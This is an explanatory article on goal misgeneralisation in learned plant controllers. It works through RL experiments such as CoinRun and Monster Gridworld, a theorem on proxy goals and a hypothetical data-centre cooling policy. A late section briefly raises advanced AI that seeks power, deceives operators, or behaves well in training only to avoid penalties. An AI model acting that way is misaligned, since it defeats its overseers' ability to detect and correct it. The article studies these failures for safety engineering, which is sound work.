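# Goal misgeneralisation and adversarially induced misalignment in industrial AI controllers

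## How a learned controller runs a plant, and how conditions shift

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a machine-learning system keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but pursues the wrong goal, even though its training reward was correct. In an industrial plant, that system is a learned controller, whose rule for choosing actions comes from training on data or in simulation instead of being written by an engineer. An attacker can deliberately cause much the same result by falsifying the controller's sensor readings or tampering with its training. This is called induced misalignment if the controller competently pursues a goal its operator did not set, but not if the attack merely causes disruption.

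Goal misgeneralisation and adversarially induced misalignment can both leave a controller running the plant smoothly towards the wrong goal. Operators then tend to have fewer warning signs than when a controller breaks down, which makes temperatures swing and alarms sound. It is hard to say how often this happens in industry, because most of the experiments use simulations, games and small robots. Learned controllers run some real cooling systems, but the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that even there, evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms.

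### The control loop

Almost all automatic control uses the same basic loop. A sensor measures some quantity in the plant, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. The controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, which is the value the quantity should have, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, pump or fan, carries out the command. The plant responds, the sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats. Outside influences on the plant, such as hot weather, are called disturbances. Safety systems separate from this loop can shut the plant down when it crosses a limit.

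Feedback works well with little knowledge of the plant, because a loop that keeps the error small keeps the measured value near its setpoint whatever the details of the pipes and pumps. But this applies only to the measured value. If a temperature sensor reads two degrees low, a perfectly tuned loop will hold the true temperature two degrees too high while the error signal shows zero.

### Three controllers

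The commonest controller is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. With the error $e$ defined as setpoint minus measurement, it computes the command

$$u(t) = K\left(e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + T_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}\right)$$

The proportional term of a PID controller reacts to the present error, the integral term to the accumulated past error, and the derivative term to where the error is heading. The integral term explains much of the method's success. It keeps growing while a constant error persists, so the command can settle only once the error is zero. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) reports that most controllers in the chemical industry are PID controllers, and it describes two weaknesses. PID theory assumes that the plant behaves linearly, which is roughly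 true close to a steady state, and engineers can enforce a limit such as a maximum reactor temperature only indirectly, through tuning. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) reports that most data centres also still use PID loops, one for each cooling unit, which operators tune cautiously by hand. Although a PID loop is crude, anyone can read its goal off the panel.

Model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead. At every step the controller takes the current state $s$ of the plant and solves an optimisation problem over the next $N$ steps:

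$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} l(x_k,u_k) + V(x_N) \quad \text{with} \quad x_0 = s,\;\; x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\;\; h(x_k,u_k)\ge 0$$

Here $f$ is a model of the plant, $l$ the cost of each step, $V$ an estimate of the costs beyond the horizon, and $h$ the limits that the plan must respect. The controller applies only the first action of the plan, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the cost may penalise distance from a setpoint or directly express energy, money or yield. The limits are explicit constraints in the problem, and MPC can guarantee that it meets them, but the guarantee depends on the model, so a plant that has drifted away from $f$ can break a limit that the plan respects. There may also be no plan that meets every limit,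 so practitioners often turn hard limits into heavy penalties.

In reinforcement learning (RL), most of the work happens before the controller is switched on. Training produces a policy, the rule the controller uses to turn observations into actions. It is usually written $\pi(a \mid o)$, the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$. In deep RL, the policy is a neural network. A training algorithm lets the policy act, scores the results, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely, over a very large number of steps. In the simplest version, the finished controller solves no optimisation problem and contains no written goal or limits. It consists of network weights, which the designers' wishes shaped during training.

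*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that Google and DeepMind built with the equipment maker Trane for the chiller plants of two facilities. Its networks predict the energy use and constraint readings that would follow from an action. At each step, the controller samples about 100,000 permitted actions, discards those it predicts will break a constraint, and chooses from the rest, mostly for low energy use. This design is partway to model predictive control (MPC), with learned predictions in place of a physical model, and gives engineers more to inspect than a policy network alone.

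The source of a controller's experience matters as much as its algorithm. Luo and colleagues had no good simulator, and their plants yielded one sample every five minutes, around 300 a day. Trial and error on live equipment is also dangerous. Meta (2022) cites the risk that a single miscalculation could cause a power loss as a reason to try out control policies in a thermal simulator. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that the company has been adjusting the airflow in its data centres since 2021 with AI methods that include a policy developed in a simulator. Given that report, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* looks too strong in calling such policies hardly deployable in real data centres.

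### Reward, return and episode

The score at each training step is the reward, always a single number. For Luo and colleagues it is the chiller plant's energy use over five minutes with a minus sign in front. What training tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from some moment on, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much future consequences count. With five-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a consequence just under six hours away counts half as much as the same consequence now, and slow damage such as compressor wear barely counts. Luo and colleagues used a fixed look-ahead window instead of discounting, partly because facility managers found it easier to understand.

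An episode is a stretch of interaction that ends with a reset. Games naturally come in episodes, but running a plant does not. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give process control as a natural example of a task that continues without end. A simulator can still divide the task into episodes, such as simulated weeks, each beginning from a fresh starting state. The policy is then trained only on the conditions that occur in those weeks.

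Sutton and Barto define the agent's goal by its reward, and they insist that designers reward what they want achieved and leave the method open. This is a fair description of the training task, but it does not establish what a trained policy will steer towards in conditions missing from its training.

### Moving valves or setting targets

A learned controller can work at different levels of a plant's control system, from driving equipment directly to setting targets for other controllers. Sutton and Barto give an example of each. In a robot arm that must move fast and smoothly, the policy sets the voltage on each motor. In a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make a useful chemical, the policy might only choose a target temperature and stirring rate, and ordinary controllers run the heaters and motors to reach them.

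Process engineers describe the same division as two layers. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) distinguish regulatory control, which holds quantities at their setpoints and is mostly PID, from setpoint scheduling above it, which adjusts those setpoints for economic reasons. Researchers have tried learning in both layers. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, combines them by including both temperature setpoints and valve positions in the same controller's actions. The controller of Luo and colleagues belongs to the upper layer. It reads 50 measurements and issues 12 values, mostly setpoints but also some commands to switch equipment on or off. The building's management system checks each action and may alter it before it reaches the machines.

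*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partner agencies in several countries, divides operational technology (the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes) into levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1 and supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3. The machine learning it lists at these levels is mostly predictive, used to spot faults early, forecast maintenance and advise operators. Learned controllers that act on their own are still less common.

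Placing the policy in the upper layer has advantages because the policy acts slowly there, people can read its outputs, and the loops below smooth over small mistakes. But those loops don't protect against a bad target, because a PID loop tracks a bad setpoint as closely as a good one.

### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a controller was trained in and those it meets in use. The phrase is loose, and Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, tighten it by splitting one step of interaction into factors. For state $s$, observation $o$, action $a$, next state $s'$ and reward $r$,

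$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

A shift is a change in the mechanism behind at least one factor. Data can look different without a shift, as when outdoor temperature falls at night and the training weather included the same nightly drop.

For a plant, sorting shifts by whether an engineer would find a change in the sensor readings, the plant's dynamics, the disturbances or the production targets is more convenient. Sensors correspond to the factor $p(o\mid s)$ and targets to the reward factor. Dynamics and disturbances share the factor $p(s'\mid s,a)$, but Bloor and colleagues' plant model, $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,d_t)$, separates changes in the plant $f$ from disturbances $d_t$ outside their usual range. This sorting omits two of Wibowo and colleagues' categories. The starting state matters little in a plant that runs for months, and engineers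 can test a changed implementation, such as a network compressed to fit a smaller computer, before they install it.

Sensor readings can change even when the plant hasn't, so that the same state produces different numbers. Luo and colleagues found this by comparing a thermometer at a chiller's outlet with one in the common pipe it fed. The two should have agreed when no other chiller was running, but they had drifted apart, and the data jumped when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors. Such a change can be impossible to detect from the readings themselves. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera is mirrored. It sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, and the mirrored picture can reveal the change only once the agent moves. None of the studies they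 mapped had tested this kind of shift, an uncomfortable gap because false readings are also an attacker's most obvious tool.

**Plant dynamics** shift when the same action in the same state comes to have a different effect. Mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion foul a chiller's heat exchangers over months or years, so a given setpoint takes more and more energy until a crew cleans them and efficiency returns at once. Catalysts lose activity and valves wear. Software changes can also shift the dynamics. During the trials run by Luo and colleagues, engineers several times changed the program that passes the controller's actions to the equipment, so the policy was in effect controlling a slightly different plant.

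**Disturbances** are conditions the controller cannot change, such as weather, load and raw material. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a data-centre cooling system in which the disturbances are the servers' power draw and the temperature of the incoming chilled water. In a refinery they would include the make-up of the crude oil. How much disturbances vary depends on the site. Luo and colleagues found that demand in commercial buildings changes with occupancy, while demand in Google's data centres is fairly stable. Unfamiliar combinations deserve as much attention as extreme values, because a policy may have been trained on heatwaves and on nearly idle servers but never on both together.

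Production targets can change while the plant stays the same. Its owners may want a different grade of product, a lower temperature limit, or less electricity use at peak prices. Some policies take the target as an input, and Bloor and colleagues describe goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains one policy to serve many setpoints. A policy without such an input keeps controlling the plant to its old target until someone retrains it.

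Any of these changes can occur while the plant is running or be present from the first day. A simulator never matches its plant exactly, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) treats this "reality gap" as a basic robustness problem for policies trained in simulation. Success against one kind of shift does not carry over to the others. In the benchmarks and small grid-world experiments that Wibowo and colleagues examined, the ranking of methods changed with the component that had shifted, and no method always ranked first. A supplier's claim that a controller is "robust to distribution shift" is therefore of little use unless the supplier specifies the kind of shift.

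### A cooling plant for a server hall

The running example is a hypothetical plant that cools a hall of server racks. Cooling units blow chilled air to the front of the racks, the servers heat it as it passes through, and the warm air flows back to the units as return air. Each rack has a temperature sensor at its air inlet, and there is a single sensor in the return-air stream. Real halls have both kinds of sensor. STULZ's *Data Center Temperature Control*, a cooling manufacturer's guide, calls control by return-air temperature the most widespread type, and ENERGY STAR's *Use Sensors and Controls*, from the US government's energy-efficiency programme, describes central systems that use server-inlet and return-air readings together.

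The learned controller belongs to the upper layer. Every five minutes its policy chooses a target for the temperature of the supply air and a target for the airflow, and PID loops move the chilled-water valves and drive the fans to match. Its designers want every rack to stay below a temperature limit at the lowest energy cost. They trained the policy in a simulator with the reward

$$r_t = -E_t - \lambda \,\max\left(0,\; T^{\text{hot}}_t - T^{\text{max}}\right)$$

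where $E_t$ is the energy the plant used in the step, $T^{\text{hot}}_t$ the reading at the hottest rack, $T^{\text{max}}$ the limit, and $\lambda$ a weight large enough that overheating never pays. The simulated cooling task in *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) has much the same shape, with two temperature settings as actions and a score based on power use and air temperature.

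The policy receives the return-air reading along with the readings from all the racks, but the reward does not include the return-air reading. In the simulator, server load changes across the whole hall together, so the return-air temperature, though several degrees warmer than the rack inlets, almost always rises and falls with the temperature of the hottest rack.

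## The view that a controller can competently pursue the wrong goal

In the simulated server hall, a policy can earn a high total reward by keeping the hottest rack below its limit, as the designers intend. It can earn almost as much by keeping the return air below a matching temperature and ignoring the racks. Alignment researchers argue that training can produce either policy. If it produces the second, the mistake may stay hidden until a rack overheats while the return air stays cool.

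Researchers settled on the name "goal misgeneralisation" for this failure in 2022. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first called it "objective robustness failure", but adopted the newer term from Rohin Shah of DeepMind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Shah's group published further examples the same year. Langosco and colleagues trace informal discussion of the idea back to at least 2016, but they ran the first experiments.

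### What counts, and what does not

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for an agent trained on a reward $R$ that expresses the intended goal. It occurs if some aspect of the environment changes after training and the agent then earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, $\tilde R$. This second reward is a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as $R$ in training but not in some other conditions.

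*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that covers any learning system. It also requires that the system still be capable of the intended goal in the new conditions, meaning that a little further tuning would make it do the task well. The cooling policy would probably qualify, since it already receives the rack readings and can raise and lower air temperatures. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. They don't require the network to represent the goal internally or to desire it. Langosco and colleagues add a formal test for goal-directed behaviour, which bears on the separate dispute over whether "goal" is the right word.

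The definition excludes capability failure, in which a controller no longer does anything competently after a shift. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with a game-playing agent whose screen image they corrupt by changing the contrast. Shah and colleagues turned another agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. A cooling policy might fail in the same way if its temperature sensors began reporting Fahrenheit instead of Celsius.

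Goal misgeneralisation differs from what researchers call specification gaming, in which designers reward the wrong thing and a system scores highly while behaving in ways they dislike. A system that misgeneralises its goal scores poorly on its own training reward, as Langosco and colleagues point out, so engineers can tell the two apart by checking that score. If the cooling plant's designers had mistakenly penalised hot return air instead of hot racks, a policy that let racks overheat would still earn a good score, and they could correct the formula and retrain. Their actual formula penalises hot racks, so the score would fall as soon as the racks overheated, and the formula would contain no error to correct.

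The distinction is harder to make when nobody wrote the reward as a formula. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human judgements to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This could be goal misgeneralisation, if the training questions were mostly innocent. But the people who judged the answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded such advice. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right. A plant reward like the one for the server hall avoids this difficulty, because an engineer can compute it for any condition, even one that never came up in training.

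### A coin, a corner and a pile of keys

Langosco and colleagues ran their main experiments on Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate a new level for each round. Its makers designed it to make agents learn general skills instead of memorising moves. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

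The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often that happens with an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin slightly less often than the invisible one. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds, and their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

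Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made Langosco and colleagues' agents much better at going to it. Shah and colleagues got the same improvement by varying its position within the last fifth of the level, after which their agents found it wherever it was. The earlier failure therefore arose because training hadn't required the agents to track the coin's position, not because they couldn't see or reach it.

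Langosco and colleagues also built two variants of a maze game. In one, a mouse learned to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When the team moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large. So an agent can learn a proxy that doesn't perfectly match the goal in training.

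In the other variant, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and was then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer intended. If the task was to collect lines, the agent had learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

In a follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) complicate the reading that agents prefer colour to shape. They noticed that shrinking the game's image to the size the agent received made the line vanish about half the time, and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They rebuilt the game without that flaw, and the first agent they trained still went for the gem. They then trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which sets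 the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most went for the yellow gem over a red line. When the line was green instead of red, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most kept their skill at the maze.

The likely explanation is that computers store yellow as a mix of the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. Agents that had used the green channel would then go to a green line. This explains much of the variation between agents, but not all of it. In a further run of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

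The seed result may be the most worrying early finding for a plant. Two controllers trained by the same procedure may pass the same acceptance test while relying on different sensors. If engineers retrain a controller after a software update, they can't assume the new one will respond to unusual conditions as the old one did, even if nobody changed the simulator or the reward. This is an inference from toy mazes, but it is easy to check by training several copies and comparing them.

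Keys and Chests, the last of the Procgen tasks, involves a different kind of proxy. The agent collects keys, uses one to open each chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always scarce. Langosco and colleagues then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it even spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

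Keys are a means to the intended goal, and a policy trained where such a means is scarce can learn to hoard it. Similarly, a cooling controller might learn to keep a chilled-water tank full because a full tank always led to reward in the simulator, and later use electricity to fill it for a half-empty hall.

### When the agent's own skill causes the shift

In all these experiments somebody changed the environment from outside, but Shah and colleagues showed that an agent can cause such a change itself. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earns 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster, but if it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and uses up the shield. The best plan is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

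Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and tested them on episodes of 200. Some monsters almost always remain during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields is nearly always sensible. In the longer episodes, the agents often played well enough to kill every monster, which had rarely happened in training. They then kept collecting shields, and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps, which had experienced periods without monsters, behaved almost identically to those trained on 200.

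Apples earned points in training and shields never did, so the information needed to tell the two goals apart was available, but it made too little difference to the score. The failure was also only partial, as the short-episode agents' behaviour fell somewhere between the correct behaviour and pursuing shields above all else.

Of the early examples, this one applies most naturally to industry. A controller trained on simulated weeks and then left running for months can bring the plant into states that a simulated week is too short to reach, particularly if the controller performs well. A second grid-world from the same researchers has no episodes. An agent earns reward by felling trees, which grow back faster when more are standing, and it keeps learning as it acts. Once it became good at felling, it usually cleared the whole grid and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it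 learned to limit its felling. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never grew back after the agent cleared the grid.

Most of these examples were built to fail, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so they are poor evidence of how often the problem would arise by itself. One example, however, arose by accident. Other DeepMind researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional landscape in a correct order that changed each time. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it around the obstacles from one penalty to the next, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random.

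This agent received its past rewards as an input, so at every step it had evidence that it was going wrong. That evidence had never been useful in training, because following the partner had always worked. Similarly, the cooling policy receives the overheating rack's reading but does not necessarily act on it. In the sphere experiment, the agent also trained to predict the partner's position alongside its main task, which may have encouraged the failure by making it unusually easy to learn to follow the partner.

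More recently, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities in what agents do after a shift. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Some learned one target and others learned two in sequence. They then tested each agent in 276 kinds of maze, each containing a different pair of objects, many of them unfamiliar. The agents' choices followed a pattern, which they would not have done if the agents had merely been confused. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back.

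They also found that agents kept favouring features of their first target after a second stage of training that gave no reward for those features. This matters to engineers who train a controller in a simulator and then tune it on the real plant, because the tuning may not erase a proxy learned in the simulator. The 90% figure is not an estimate for plants, though, because it comes from mazes eight squares wide with two objects in them.

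### Why training cannot tell the two goals apart

Langosco and colleagues propose two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since otherwise the agent breaks down when conditions shift. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Both are easy to meet. A simulator with varied weather and server load will produce a skilful cooling policy, but if load always rises and falls across the whole hall together, training will not distinguish keeping the racks cool from keeping the return air cool.

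Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, expressed this mathematically. They call one complete configuration of the environment a level, written $\theta$. In a maze game, a level is one layout with the cheese in one place. For a plant, it would be one full set of conditions, including the weather, the load on each rack and the state of the equipment. $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ is the same quantity under the proxy goal $\tilde R$.

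A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \;\subseteq\; \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

In a maze with the cheese in the usual corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so training there can never penalise a policy that perfectly pursues the proxy goal of reaching the corner.

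A level is *$C$-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible return under the intended goal by more than $C$:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) \;<\; \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C$$

In what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from $\alpha$ in training to $\beta$ in use. The shift is dangerous when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

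No real training run finds the exact best policy, so the paper's Theorem 1 assumes that training ends with some policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy within this tolerance that, once in use, is optimal for the proxy goal but falls short of the best return under the intended goal by more than $\beta C$.

The proof is short, and it amounts to constructing the bad policy. In every distinguishing level, let the policy do one of the things that are best for the proxy and worse than the best by more than $C$ for the intended goal. In every other level, let it do anything that is best for the proxy. In non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition. In distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, because no return lies outside the range from 0 to 1. Averaging over training and over use gives

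$$\text{shortfall in training} \;\le\; \alpha \cdot 1 \;\le\; \varepsilon, \qquad\quad \text{shortfall in use} \;>\; \beta\, C$$

How badly the policy behaves in the rare conditions has little effect on whether it passes. Even total failure there lowers the average by at most $\alpha$, and ordinary training maximises an average.

The theorem establishes that such a policy exists and is good enough to pass, but the authors deliberately leave out whether training will produce it. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are simpler to compute than the intended goal, or that give more frequent feedback. By that reasoning, training would favour one return-air reading over the maximum of several dozen rack readings. This is a plausible guess, but the seed experiments suggest that chance also plays a part.

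If $\alpha$ is exactly zero, greater precision from more training steps, a larger network or a tighter tolerance can't separate the proxy from the intended goal, because all the training data fit both equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a lemma for this case. Its proof assumes that the two goals have exactly the same best policies everywhere in training and that, somewhere outside training, every policy that is best for the proxy does very badly at the intended goal. Under these assumptions, a training process that may return any robustly capable agent that is optimal in training may return one that misgeneralises.

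Experiments suggest that the danger persists even when the share of distinguishing levels is well above zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid-worlds, two of which closely follow the corner maze and Keys and Chests, and varied $\alpha$. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agents in those two worlds pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the third, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues' figure for CoinRun was 2%. Because the threshold varies between environments, engineers cannot adopt a single percentage as a safe minimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret as a remedy.

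### The calculation for the cooling plant

In the server hall, the proxy goal is "keep the return-air reading low", at the least energy cost. Suppose that in the simulator the return air is always $\delta$ degrees warmer than the hottest rack inlet. The proxy can then take the form

$$\tilde r_t = -E_t - \lambda \,\max\left(0,\; T^{\text{ret}}_t - (T^{\text{max}} + \delta)\right)$$

where $T^{\text{ret}}_t$ is the return-air reading and the other symbols are those of the designers' reward. As long as $T^{\text{ret}}_t = T^{\text{hot}}_t + \delta$, this equals the designers' reward at every step. The two goals have the same best policies, and every simulated week of that kind is non-distinguishing.

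The gap is less steady in real halls. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* describes two common airflow faults. Cold air can bypass the racks and go straight back to the cooling units, which lowers the return reading without cooling any server. Hot exhaust can also recirculate into the rack inlets, which warms the servers' intake. Either fault narrows the gap, and so can moving most of the computing work onto a few racks.

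Suppose, with invented but reasonable numbers, that the rack limit is 27°C and the usual gap is 10 degrees, so the proxy policy keeps the return air at or below 37°C. If the gap shrinks to 4 degrees, the return air is cooler than the policy requires, and the policy saves energy by cutting the cooling until the reading is back at 37°C. The hottest rack is then at 33°C, six degrees over its limit. The industry guidelines that NREL reproduces put the top of the recommended range for server intake air at 27°C, and the most that equipment in the strictest of the four listed classes should tolerate at 32°C.

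To apply Theorem 1, we treat each simulated week as a level and scale the returns from 0 to 1. All values in the table are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning for the cooling plant | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Share of simulated weeks in which the racks and the return air come apart | 0.005 |
| $\beta$ | Share of such weeks in the real hall | 0.6 |
| $C$ | Return lost in such a week by the policy that tracks return air | 0.8 |
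| $\varepsilon$ | How far below the best average return training may stop | 0.01 |

One simulated week in 200 could expose the wrong policy. The policy's average loss in training is $0.005 \times 0.8 = 0.004$, which is within the tolerance of 0.01, so it passes. The hall's operators then begin to concentrate work on a few racks, and the share of weeks that could expose the policy rises to 0.6. Its average loss rises to $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, 120 times as much, although the policy has not changed. These figures use the minimum loss in such a week, $C = 0.8$, but the loss could be as high as 1. The policy would then lose 0.005 in training, which still passes, and 0.6 in use.

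An engineer who looked only at average return would struggle to distinguish a shortfall of 0.004 from the ordinary variation between simulated weeks. Looking at the worst weeks separately would reveal the shortfall immediately, provided the simulator generated any such weeks.

The choice of proxy is plausible because human engineers make the same substitution when they control cooling by return-air temperature. NREL advises operators to control supply temperature and airflow by the air entering the servers instead. ENERGY STAR recommends the same and warns that too little cooling could make equipment fail. When an engineer builds a loop around the return-air sensor, a colleague can see that choice in the drawings and question it, whereas a policy network that had come to rely on the same sensor would leave no such record.

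### Why a capable failure may be worse than a breakdown

Langosco and colleagues, who named the problem, think it can be more dangerous than a capability failure. A broken controller can cause only the accidents that result from incompetence. An agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach states that an incompetent one would never reach, and the researchers argue that these states may be arbitrarily bad. Their slides describe this as "non-random failure, targeted at achieving a goal".

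A capable plant controller is mainly one that corrects for disturbances, and it will also correct for people's attempts to help. Suppose a technician notices the hot racks and wheels in a portable cooling unit. The hall gets cooler, the return-air reading drops below 37°C, and the policy cuts the main cooling until the reading climbs back. This undoes much of the technician's work within the hour. A controller stuck at fixed settings would have left the extra cooling in place.

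The experiments support this argument only in part. The anti-expert example supports it most clearly, because standing still or wandering at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, while competently following the anti-expert led to heavy losses. In CoinRun, however, an agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, the same as one that falls into a pit at the start. Competence makes the outcome worse only where pursuing the proxy does harm, and only as far as the controller can affect the system. The cooling policy would stop heating the racks when the return air reached 37°C, and the damage would depend on how far the gap had closed. A controller stuck with its fans off could do more harm in an afternoon than this policy would.

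Much of the alarm in this literature concerns systems far more capable than a cooling controller. Langosco and colleagues worry about advanced AI that might seek power or deceive its operators in pursuit of a proxy. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe a hypothetical system that behaves well in training only because it has worked out that bad behaviour would be penalised. A policy that sets an air temperature and a fan speed every five minutes can do none of this. But its training is ambiguous in the same way, and that ambiguity requires no intelligence beyond the skill to hold a temperature steady.

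## The view that shifts are an engineering problem with known remedies

To a control engineer, the overheated rack looks like a familiar fault, a controller running in conditions it wasn't tuned for. Most controllers face this eventually, as heat exchangers foul, aircraft climb into thin air or feedstocks vary, and engineers had ways of coping with it long before anyone trained a neural network to run a plant. On this view, a learned controller needs the same treatment as any other controller that engineers don't fully trust. They find out where it works, keep it there, limit what it can command and have something simpler ready to take over, all without needing to know what goal it has learned or whether it has one.

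### The standard remedies

Gain scheduling handles changes that engineers can foresee and measure. A controller's gains are the numbers that set how strongly it reacts, such as $K$ in the PID formula, and gains that suit a chiller at full load may make it oscillate at low load. The engineer therefore picks a set of operating conditions, works out good gains for each, and has the controller look up the right ones as conditions change. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, build such a schedule for an aircraft. They approximate the equations of flight around several steady flight conditions, each with its own linear model:

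$$\dot x = A_i x + B_i u + d_i$$

Here $x$ is the deviation of the fast-changing quantities, such as roll rate, from their values at condition $i$, $u$ is the deflections of the control surfaces, and $d_i$ is a constant offset. For each condition they calculate the gain matrix $K_i$ that minimises a quadratic cost. The resulting table of gains covers the whole range of flight. In the server hall, a similar table might have outdoor temperature along one side and total server load along the other.

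A gain schedule helps only with the variables in its table. For everything else, engineers rely on robustness margins. The gain margin is the factor by which a loop's gain can grow before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle. Engineers need both because their model of a plant always leaves out some fast behaviour, such as the flexing of a structure or the lag of a valve.

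Stability margins don't protect against a wrong setpoint, so engineers also restrict the controller from outside. They validate it over an operating envelope, for example outdoor temperatures from −10 to 40°C and server loads from 20% to 90%, and disengage it outside those limits. They limit its setpoints, so the policy in the server hall could never set the supply air warmer than, say, 25°C. They also keep a fallback controller, which could be as simple as the existing PID loops holding fixed targets that an engineer chose.

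### An aircraft that tuned itself

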